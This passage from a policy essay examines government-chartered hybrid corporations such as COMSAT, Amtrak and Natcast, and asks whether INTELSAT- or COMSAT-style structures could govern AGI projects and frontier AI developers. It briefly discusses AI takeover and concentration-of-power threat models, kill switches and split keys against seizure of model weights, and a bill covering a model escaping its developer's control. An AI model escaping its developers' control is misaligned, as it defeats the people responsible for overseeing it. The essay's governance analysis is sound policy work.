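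By November 2025, Natcast had laid off most of its staff, and the government had canceled funding for three research facilities, including up to $825 million it had planned to spend on a project in Albany, New York. NIST now invites companies to apply for awards of at least $10 million and strongly recommends that they offer taxpayers a financial return. In one later round, the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in exchange for minority stakes. The Department can control this money more directly, but two former officials told Zhang that they expected less exploratory research as a result.

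The Natcast opinion could also cause trouble for In-Q-Tel, which likewise began at an agency's request. A vote in Congress to fund a company is not obviously a specific authorization to create one. In-Q-Tel's defenders could reply that it does not "act as an agency", because it invests in other companies' products and does not carry out a duty that Congress assigned to the CIA. They could also cite the CIA's special contracting powers. The legal answer is uncertain, but after more than 25 years of funding from Congress, In-Q-Tel is in a much stronger political position than Natcast was.

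### When is a chartered company part of the government?

The Constitution limits the government but mostly does not restrict private companies. Congress wrote in 1970 that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, would not be "an agency or establishment" of the government, the same phrase it had used for COMSAT. In the 1990s the artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. If Amtrak was private, it could refuse the advertisement without violating his right to free speech.

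In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court decided that Congress's label did not settle the constitutional question. Congress can decide whether its own statutes apply to a corporation, but it cannot exempt the government from the Constitution by calling part of it private. Under the Court's test, a corporation is part of the government for purposes of free speech if:

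1. the government created it by a special law;
2. it exists to further governmental objectives; and
3. the government "retains for itself permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors".

Amtrak met all three conditions. COMSAT met the first two, since Congress had authorized it by a special act for reasons of foreign policy and national prestige. It failed the third because the President appointed only three of its fifteen directors, so it was private under *Lebron*. The President had chosen its entire first board, but the test requires permanent power to appoint a majority.

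The Synthetic Fuels Corporation would almost certainly have been part of the government under this test, whatever its charter said, because the President appointed all seven directors. In-Q-Tel would not be, because Congress did not create it and the government does not appoint its trustees. Natcast probably would not have been either, although the Office of Legal Counsel considered it an agency under the 1945 Act. Whether a company counts as part of the government can therefore depend on the legal purpose.

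A company with three government seats on a board of fifteen could still face constitutional problems over particular decisions, because courts sometimes treat a private company's act as the government's own if officials ordered it. Some of COMSAT's acts as signatory might have qualified because the State Department gave it instructions in that role, regardless of the three government seats.

The Court returned to Amtrak in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had told Amtrak and a federal agency to write performance standards together that affected the freight companies whose tracks Amtrak used. The freight companies argued that Congress could not give a private company this regulatory power. The Court held that Amtrak counted as governmental here too. It noted that the government owned most of Amtrak's stock, could choose most of its board,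 set public goals for it, and subsidized and supervised it.

The case continued, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that Congress had violated the freight companies' right to due process by letting Amtrak, which had its own commercial interests, help regulate them. A hybrid can therefore have conflicts of interest even when it counts as part of the government.

### Can the President remove the directors?

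The President has much more control over a director he can dismiss as well as appoint. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a nonprofit board that regulates auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's members but could remove them only for good cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the President could remove the SEC's own commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control over people who used government power. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue. Congress had called the board a private corporation, but this didn't affect the result because both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

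The Court went much further on June 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without the cause the law required. The Court ruled for him 6–3 and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners. The Court reasoned that commissioners used executive power when they made binding rules, judged cases and sued on behalf of the United States, so the President had to be able to remove them at will.

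On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the governors, but she obtained a court order that kept her in her job during the case, according to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A new hybrid would find it hard to claim a similar tradition.

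*Slaughter* probably ends protection from dismissal for the heads of most regulatory commissions, but its effect on hybrids is less clear because the Court did not define the limits of executive power. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, whose directors had similar protection, gave out federal guarantees and did not regulate anybody. The government would probably argue today that spending money under an act of Congress also executes the law. The directors could reply that *Slaughter* concerned power over private parties. COMSAT's three presidential directors would have had a stronger case for independence, at least if the Attorney General was right in 1962 that they held private offices.

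The same question arose in 2025 at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. The President appointed all its directors with the Senate's consent, but Congress had declared that it was not a government agency and barred federal officials from directing or controlling it. In April the White House told three of its five directors that President Trump had removed them. The corporation sued, arguing that he could not dismiss the directors of a private nonprofit. The government relied on the ordinary rule that whoever appoints an official can also remove him unless a statute provides otherwise. Congress had set no explicit limit on removing CPB's directors.

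In June, Judge Randolph Moss refused to block the removals while the case continued, finding that the corporation had not shown it was likely to win. The directors kept working under the corporation's own bylaws, and in July the Justice Department sued them. *Slaughter* does not settle this kind of dispute, because it was about whether Congress may restrict the removal of officials who use executive power. CPB's case first raised the questions of whether its directors were federal officials at all and whether Congress had protected them from removal. The President's strongest argument was that he appointed the entire board, so the corporation seemed to meet the *Lebron* test.

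The question became much less important that July, when Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasting. The corporation began to close in August, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

Congress can still protect a board's independence in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions, which would give the Senate or a minority of members some power to block action. With such rules, however, empty seats could paralyze the board, as they did at the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

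### Is distance from politics a defect or the purpose?

Ronald Moe, a specialist in government organization at the Congressional Research Service, was one of the main critics of hybrids. In *The Emerging Federal Quasi Government* (2001), he argued that government differs from business because its power comes from public law and it must answer to elected officials. He thought hybrids blur this difference, let private interests use public advantages while avoiding public controls, and make it hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. The Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) also describes concern that hybrids make the government less able to do its basic work and less accountable.

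Jonathan Koppell's *The Politics of Quasi-Government* (2003) argued that elected officials find hybrids harder to control than ordinary agencies. Control is especially hard when a hybrid can use money and political support to influence its regulators, as Fannie Mae did for years.

Defenders of hybrids reply that distance from politicians is often the reason for creating one. A broadcaster that depends on the President's approval may be afraid to criticize him. A research center that has to show results before the next election will probably avoid work that takes fifteen years. Foreign partners may not trust a company that follows every change of administration. These are all good reasons, and the broadcaster's is the strongest because politicians are the people it needs protection from.

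But they don't justify every kind of independence. In-Q-Tel may need freedom from federal purchasing rules to work with start-ups, but that is no reason to hide how many products its customers adopt. Moe's criticism fits USEC well, because the company's distance from officials let it weigh disarmament against its profits.

Moe's preferred solution, a clear choice between a public body and a private one, would not have been enough to fix USEC. If Joseph Stiglitz was right, USEC secretly turned down Russian uranium while it was still fully public and subject to audit, public-records law and a board of presidential appointees.

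Natcast's founders made a different mistake by trying to make it independent of future politicians without first getting permission from Congress. COMSAT's charter lasted more than 37 years, and ending it took an act of Congress. The Commerce Department shut Natcast out with a letter 22 months after its trustees incorporated it.

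## Could INTELSAT be a model for an international AI project?

INTELSAT is a useful model for dividing votes and costs between the United States and its allies, but a much weaker guide to whether the allies could hold the United States to their agreement once the technology worked. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made the comparison in March 2025, and MacAskill published a detailed plan in January 2026.

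Both works are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). MacAskill and Hadshar defined it as one or more AI models that perform as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. MacAskill used a stricter definition in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which requires AGI to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and to do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

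### The case for the comparison

People who favor an international AGI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. MacAskill and Hadshar start from the premise that neither fits well, because they expect people to use AGI mainly for business. Communications satellites also earned their money from ordinary customers, although governments valued them for prestige, propaganda and military communications.

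MacAskill and Hadshar are probably right about where the revenue would come from, but commercial and military uses would be harder to separate for AGI than they were for satellites. The armed forces built their own satellites for secret traffic, so INTELSAT could remain a commercial system. A single AGI system could both write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this might make the United States less willing to share. They suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or giving full technical access only to a few founders.

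The second premise is that INTELSAT met its aims. It achieved global coverage five years after its founding, and its Soviet rival stayed small. But MacAskill and Hadshar also say that the United States could have built the system alone. It wanted partners partly because imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and partly because a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. The second reason does not apply to AGI, which can run in an American data center without any foreign government's consent.

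MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes essential equipment for producing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. This gives the allies bargaining power, but MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that it would shrink if the United States developed its own chip industry or had already bought enough chips to build AGI.

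The third premise behind using INTELSAT as a model is that weighted voting gave the United States control while giving its allies a real say. The formal rules did this, since COMSAT needed some foreign votes for important decisions. In practice, COMSAT ran the system day to day, and the other members felt bullied and ignored. This problem would probably be worse in an AGI project, because the board would depend on the developer for almost everything it knew about the models.

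INTELSAT is strongest as a model for setting up an international project quickly. Its founders signed their first agreements two years after Congress passed the 1962 Act, because the United States negotiated with a small group and postponed the hardest questions. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that anyone designing a joint AGI project should consider INTELSAT, but they do not claim that such a project would be a good idea.

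### MacAskill's plan

MacAskill expects most of the benefit of a joint project to come from two things. One is a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, so that the developer could slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race. The other is a check on the leading country's government, to stop it from becoming a dictatorship.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the second concern. Whoever ran the first AGI project would decide what its systems obeyed. If those systems then improved AI very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project might gain a large enough advantage over everyone else to become a world government in practice. Forethought is unsure how fast or concentrated this would be, but thinks the possibility deserves serious attention.

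The plan's nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries and companies could buy shares later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. This is an awkward choice, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is one of the main reasons the United States needs partners.

Members would agree not to train any model outside the project using more than 10²⁷ computing operations, unless the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model would be unable to automate much AI research. Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries off from trade in AI.

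The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so a $1 trillion run would cost the United States $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion. INTELSAT's first members expected to spend $200 million, or about $2 billion in today's money.

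### One vote under the plan

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 percent to later investors. Voting power depends on shares, but companies and individuals cannot vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, but major ones need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the developer, limiting what the AI can be trained to obey, deploying a model, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and amending the treaty. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but his draft treaty leaves this out.

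The table compares a major board decision, such as whether to deploy a new model, with an ordinary one, such as a routine budget. It assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares.

| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision under the draft treaty | Major decision under the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
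| All Five Eyes countries | 59.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The United States could pass the budget or veto any decision alone, but it could not deploy the model alone. The founders' consent rule matters greatly to the smaller founders. Under the summary, any four of them could block a deployment, but under the draft treaty the United States could win the vote without them by persuading enough later investors.

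When Forethought posted the plan on the forum LessWrong, one reader called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, believing they would hold 67 percent of the votes. All nine founders together would hold that share, but the objection largely stands, since nine rich countries could still decide everything for the rest of the world. MacAskill concedes that this would be unjust to most people. He defends it as perhaps the only arrangement that the United States would accept and that would still give other countries some control.

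Another weakness, which is easier to fix, is that the plan does not specify what happens to the votes of shares that companies own or that nobody has bought yet. If those shares do not count, the United States would start with 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to make every major decision alone under the draft treaty. It would keep this power until countries had bought more than one of the 23 points on sale. The founders' consent rule would prevent this, so omitting that rule from the treaty would be a serious mistake.

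### Could the partners stop a seizure?

Votes matter only if the United States respects the result, so MacAskill's plan puts half of the project's computing power in other founding countries and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. It also divides each model's encrypted weights among the founders, so that six of them must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights.

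MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In practice the project would probably split the key that unlocks the weights. Call the key *s*. The project picks five random numbers and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values determine the polynomial, and therefore *s*, which is f(0). Five values reveal nothing, because every possible key still fits them.

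Splitting the key protects weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them to run a model, and half of its computers would be in the United States. If the US government seized those data centers while they were running, it might not need anyone's share of the key.

The kill switches are meant for that situation, but MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version that no single foreign country could trigger. Each country would regularly send a signed message to the data centers, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. MacAskill mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would probably find this easier to accept because it would keep its own chips, but that would also make the alternative less effective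 at stopping a seizure.

MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make to get the United States to join. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or start a rival, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. The threats help explain why the United States might sign, but most of them would stop being effective once the country had AGI.

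### Would the United States give up control later?

The 1964 agreements favored the United States, but they committed it to renegotiate, and in 1973 it lost its majority. MacAskill's draft treaty copies the commitment to renegotiate. It calls for permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions for a world with AGI once they have had time to think and have AI to help them.

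INTELSAT is weak evidence that an international AI project would work. In 1964 everybody expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away control it expected to lose anyway. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if AGI increased its lead. The draft treaty has no provision for what happens if the members fail to agree on permanent terms, and the United States could veto any amendment.

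The definition of AGI further weakens the promise. A system that could do almost every job, but at a higher cost than human workers, would not start the five-year period. A system that could do any office job but could not repair a roof might not start it either. An expert committee would settle doubtful cases if necessary, but by then the United States could have had an extremely powerful system for years.

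Forethought also wants to fix each country's voting power in advance, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. This is sensible, but it removes one of the things that reduced American power in INTELSAT, where, after 1973, votes depended on how much each country used the satellites. A treaty that automatically cut the American share on a set date would be a stronger commitment than a promise to negotiate.

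### Secrets and private companies

INTELSAT gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. An AGI project could not safely do the same, and MacAskill accepts that more partners could make secrets harder to protect. He proposes keeping the founding group small, securing the weights, and giving outsiders enough benefits to reduce their incentive to steal. But securing the weights, even by dividing them, does not protect research methods that employees remember. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI laboratory modeled on CERN, with staff from all over the world.

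Private companies are a bigger problem for the comparison. The US government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, whereas private companies own almost all of the advanced chips used for AI and lead its development. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved as AI needs more money and energy and becomes more important militarily. MacAskill would offer the companies contracts and shares. Bostrom doubts this would satisfy them, since a company might prefer to run its own AGI project rather than do contract work for someone else's.

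The plan would therefore depend on the ban on training outside the project. Congress decided in 1962 who would own an industry that barely existed, but a government that joined MacAskill's project would have to stop large companies from doing work they had already started.

### Rival proposals

Bostrom would rather build on AI companies, using a model he calls open global investment. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments, while the host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies. Shares of different classes could carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. He argues that this would be faster than a treaty, need less public money and give powerful people everywhere a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights. He admits that other governments might find an official partnership more legitimate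 and might pay less tax to the United States under one.

Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality). A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. This is a fair argument against an American national project, but he gives no Gini figure for an INTELSAT-style one.

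Forethought's main objection to private development is that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outmaneuver or ignore the board. One LessWrong commenter added that the heads of the leading companies might all be Americans with similar views, which would make them more of a clique than the leaders of several countries. Bostrom's model is easier to start because large AI companies already sell shares, but it relies even more on the host government to keep its promises.

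Neither model would stop China from building AGI. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. Another LessWrong reader compared the situation to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the reader thought failed because the arms race had already begun.

Other proposals include China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. A technical body would set limits on AI research and development, and the treaty would centralize only the functions that need it. This would directly address the most dangerous race, but the two countries would have to agree on limits before either knew who was winning.

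*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global AI project as one possible way to end such limits. It finds that the project might need unprecedented cooperation between governments and, if successful, could become powerful relative to any single member. If the limits could end only after a particular country joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an American-led partnership of allies and companies with national regulation and two institutions modeled on nuclear ones.

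MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks an intelligence explosion might be milder than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the group does not plan to pursue most of this work further. Under a more modest idea in the series, the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI reached agreed thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for this, since INTELSAT's founders took two years to reach a temporary agreement about satellites.

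## Could a COMSAT-style charter govern a frontier AI developer?

A charter like COMSAT's would probably do little to control a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, because three presidential appointees on a board of fifteen could not stop a dangerous project. Congress could give the appointees a veto, but a President who could dismiss them would then control that veto. Congress could get most of the intended benefits of a charter, with less risk, by regulating every developer and making any public stake non-voting.

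In 1965 Levin asked how far COMSAT could serve as a "prototype" for other fields in which the government wanted to hand its large scientific investments to private owners. He thought this depended on whether the safeguards inside the company and the structure of its industry could reconcile fast growth with widely shared benefits. Drawing on the economist Carl Kaysen, he wrote that a government can limit business power by spreading it among many firms, controlling it from outside, or making the firm itself responsible for how it uses that power. He thought the 1962 Act relied mainly on making COMSAT itself responsible.

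The sale of USEC was the kind of case Levin had in mind, because the government was selling a business it had built. Private investors have paid for most of the work at the leading AI companies, so Congress has little to hand over. It would use a charter to gain influence over existing companies.

### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

The most ambitious plan for public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. He released the text on June 18, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would give half their stock to a public fund. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that seven commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares "to block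 decisions that hurt the American people". The government would also get as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* reports that commissioners would have to sell their holdings in the companies, and that firms such as Google would have to split off their AI businesses.

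Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would probably have to sell 5 percent of its shares every year to make these payments. The public's stake, and its votes, would fall from 50 percent of each company to about 39 percent after five years and 30 percent after ten.

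TAG24 gave the bill "virtually no chance" of passing, and it does not appear to have advanced by the end of November.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed a much smaller arrangement, in which it would give the government 5 percent of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Other leading AI companies would also contribute 5 percent. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not offering board seats (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $125 per American, and a 5 percent annual payout would give each person about $6 a year.

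The talks were still "conceptual" in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, and a deal might need an act of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the White House seems to have announced a deal since.

In October, Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval, but chose to keep control of the contribution. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that the company would own the fund and that its board could add more shares as the company's value grew. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that AI companies had not decided who would choose the people their plans would help.

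The White House accord of September 29 does not provide for public shares or public board seats. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal way to enforce it.

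On December 3 the companies met administration officials and agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to "aim" for a first committee meeting by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. She has an interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells AI assessments, but a one-page accord leaves little room for rules about who qualifies as an auditor or who can dismiss one.

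### Has anyone proposed a federal charter?

On October 1, Representative Pramila Jayapal announced a legislative framework that would require a federal charter for every AI company that does business in the United States (*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). As of November 28, she had not introduced a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

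Under Jayapal's plan, Congress would approve each AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve the smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. The government could also revoke a charter, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

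Jayapal is concerned with much more than catastrophes. Her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), begins with a college student who, she says, died after ChatGPT gave him false medical information. Her framework also covers copyright, surveillance and pay.

It resembles COMSAT's charter in that it reserves board seats and has Congress authorize large companies one by one. But it is mainly a licensing system for a whole industry, and it gives the public no shares. Nobody appears to have proposed a true COMSAT-style charter, which would create a single private AI company with a special national role and directors appointed by the President.

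The November elections could change the prospects of all these plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House by at least 259–173 and the Senate by 56–44. Bills that the old Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and President Trump opposes strict regulation of AI, though he has been friendlier to public stakes.

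### How the starting conditions differ

| | COMSAT, 1962–64 | Frontier AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | One new company with no shareholders yet | Several established companies |
| Capital | $196 million from its first share sale | $65 billion in one recent Anthropic funding round |
| What the government controlled | Every American rocket that could launch a satellite | Contracts and export permits, but few of the computers |
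| Product | Channels sold mainly to carriers at regulated prices | General-purpose models sold to almost anyone |
| Main political worry about speed | Private companies would build too slowly | Private companies are moving too fast |

COMSAT's investors knew when they bought their shares that the president would appoint some of its directors, so Congress took nothing from them. The owners of an existing AI company could argue that adding government-appointed directors or forcing a transfer of stock took their property, and could demand compensation. Congress would have a better legal position if it offered something in return, such as public money or access to government computers. But companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately need such a bargain much less than COMSAT, which relied on the government for rockets.

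Private capital also makes it harder for a developer to stop. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. The company would therefore owe roughly $414 billion even if it paused, which would put pressure on its directors regardless of who appointed them.

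A charter's purpose is also harder to write when the company's product is general-purpose. The FCC could judge whether the price of a satellite circuit was reasonable, but no list of permitted activities would separate an AI model's safe uses from its dangerous ones. Even Jayapal's framework does not yet define an "AI company".

The biggest difference is the charter's purpose. Congress created COMSAT to get satellites sooner than the market would supply them. By contrast, a 2026 poll reported by The National found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. COMSAT's charter was good at attracting money and engineers, but a charter for an AI developer would mainly need a way to stop work that the company's managers and investors wanted to continue.

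### A hypothetical board of fifteen

Suppose Congress chartered one AI developer with fifteen directors. The President would appoint some of them (the "government directors"), and private shareholders would elect the rest. The charter would have four aims: to give the state the information it needs about the company's models, to ensure that someone can stop dangerous training or a dangerous release, to prevent a President from using the company for his own ends, and to give the public a share of the profits.

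The number of government directors is the simplest thing to change. This table assumes that everyone votes, that a proposal needs eight votes to pass, and that all the government directors oppose it.

| Government directors | Private directors who must join them to defeat the proposal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 12 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 8 | None |

If the private directors vote together, they can outvote seven government directors as easily as three. With a majority of eight, the government controls everything, including prices, hiring and what the models tell people about politics. A permanent right to appoint eight would probably also make the company part of the government under the *Lebron* test. Adding government directors is therefore a poor way to stop one kind of decision, because it gives the government either too little power or far too much.

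A limited veto would work better. The charter could require the consent of two of the three government directors before the company began a training run above a certain size or released a model that had failed specified safety tests. The other directors would decide everything else.

Whether the government directors' silence counted as consent would matter a great deal. If the company could go ahead with a release unless they objected, managers would have reason to tell them about it late. If the company needed their consent, a President could block a release by leaving their seats empty. The charter could reduce the risk of vacancies by letting directors stay until their successors took office. It could also make each veto expire after, say, sixty days unless an outside regulator upheld it, so that two people could not close the company indefinitely.

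The government can have a veto without having directors on a company's board. In 2025 it took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it block some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The rules for **removal** determine who controls the government directors' veto. If the President can dismiss these directors at will, he could order two of them to block the company's next release until it makes its models flatter him or hands over what his opponents have typed into them. The company would be under more pressure to agree if the release were more valuable.

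Congress could try to prevent this by allowing directors to be removed only for misconduct. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts might strike down that protection for anyone who uses executive power, and a legal power to forbid a private training run looks a lot like executive power. Because an ordinary vote on a company board does not, Congress could more securely protect directors who had only that vote, but they would be less able to stop a training run.

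Another body, such as a scientific academy, could choose the directors. This would make the directors harder for a President to control, but also harder for voters to control. If the directors exercised government power, however, the Constitution might require the President or one of his officials to appoint them.

The directors' duty affects how they should vote even if nobody threatens them. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion would earn an extra $8 billion by releasing a model now instead of in three months, but the early release has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion in total. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion and the early release looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone is $10 billion, so the early release is bad for society unless customers would gain a good deal from having the model early.

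A director who must put the company first should vote to release the model, while one who must give equal weight to outsiders should probably vote to wait. A COMSAT-style charter that didn't specify which duty applies would leave government directors as confused as COMSAT's were. A company can broaden its directors' duty without adding government seats. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. "Balance" leaves directors a lot of freedom, however, and a charter could be firmer by requiring them to put preventing catastrophic harm first.

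The charter should also specify what government directors must report, to whom and how quickly, because ordinary directors are supposed to keep company secrets. Government directors would need their own technical staff. A board may meet only a few times a year, while a developer can find a new danger in a model and release a changed version within weeks.

The next table compares five versions.

| Version | Informs the state? | Stops dangerous work? | Resists misuse by a President? | Shares profits? |
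|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three directors, no veto, duty to the company | Poorly | No | Fairly well | No |
| Three directors, no veto, with staff and a duty to report dangers | Better | No | Fairly well | No |
| Three with the same staff and duty, a limited veto, and removal only for misconduct | Better | Yes | Partly, if courts accept the limit on removal | No |
| The same, but the President can remove them at will | Better | Only if the President wants to | Badly | No |
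| Eight directors whom the President can remove at will | Fully, if they ask | Only if the President wants to | Very badly | Perhaps, through lower prices |

The third version is the best of these, but it depends on a legal protection that may not survive. None of them is a good way to share profits, because profits go to shareholders. Congress has no reason to tie seats to shares. It could take shares without seats, as OpenAI suggested, or reserve seats without taking shares, as it did in 1962.

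### The case for a charter

The best argument for government directors is that they can act early. A board can discuss a training run before it begins, whereas an outside regulator usually has to rely on the company to disclose its plans. Government directors could also refuse consent because they were worried, without first proving to a judge the danger was real.

Under some proposals from politicians and companies, the government would intervene late. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development only if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill that would let the government stop a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure at least 50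 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. A model might have been running inside the company for weeks before officials persuaded a judge.

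This is a serious weakness in those bills, but Congress can fix it without a charter. A statute can require notice of large training runs, put inspectors inside the company, and forbid a release until a regulator approves it. Jayapal's framework includes approval before release. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require independent audits before release and require developers to give qualified testers access to their systems, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Full-time inspectors would probably learn more than three part-time directors, and COMSAT's presidential directors seldom asked difficult questions in board meetings.

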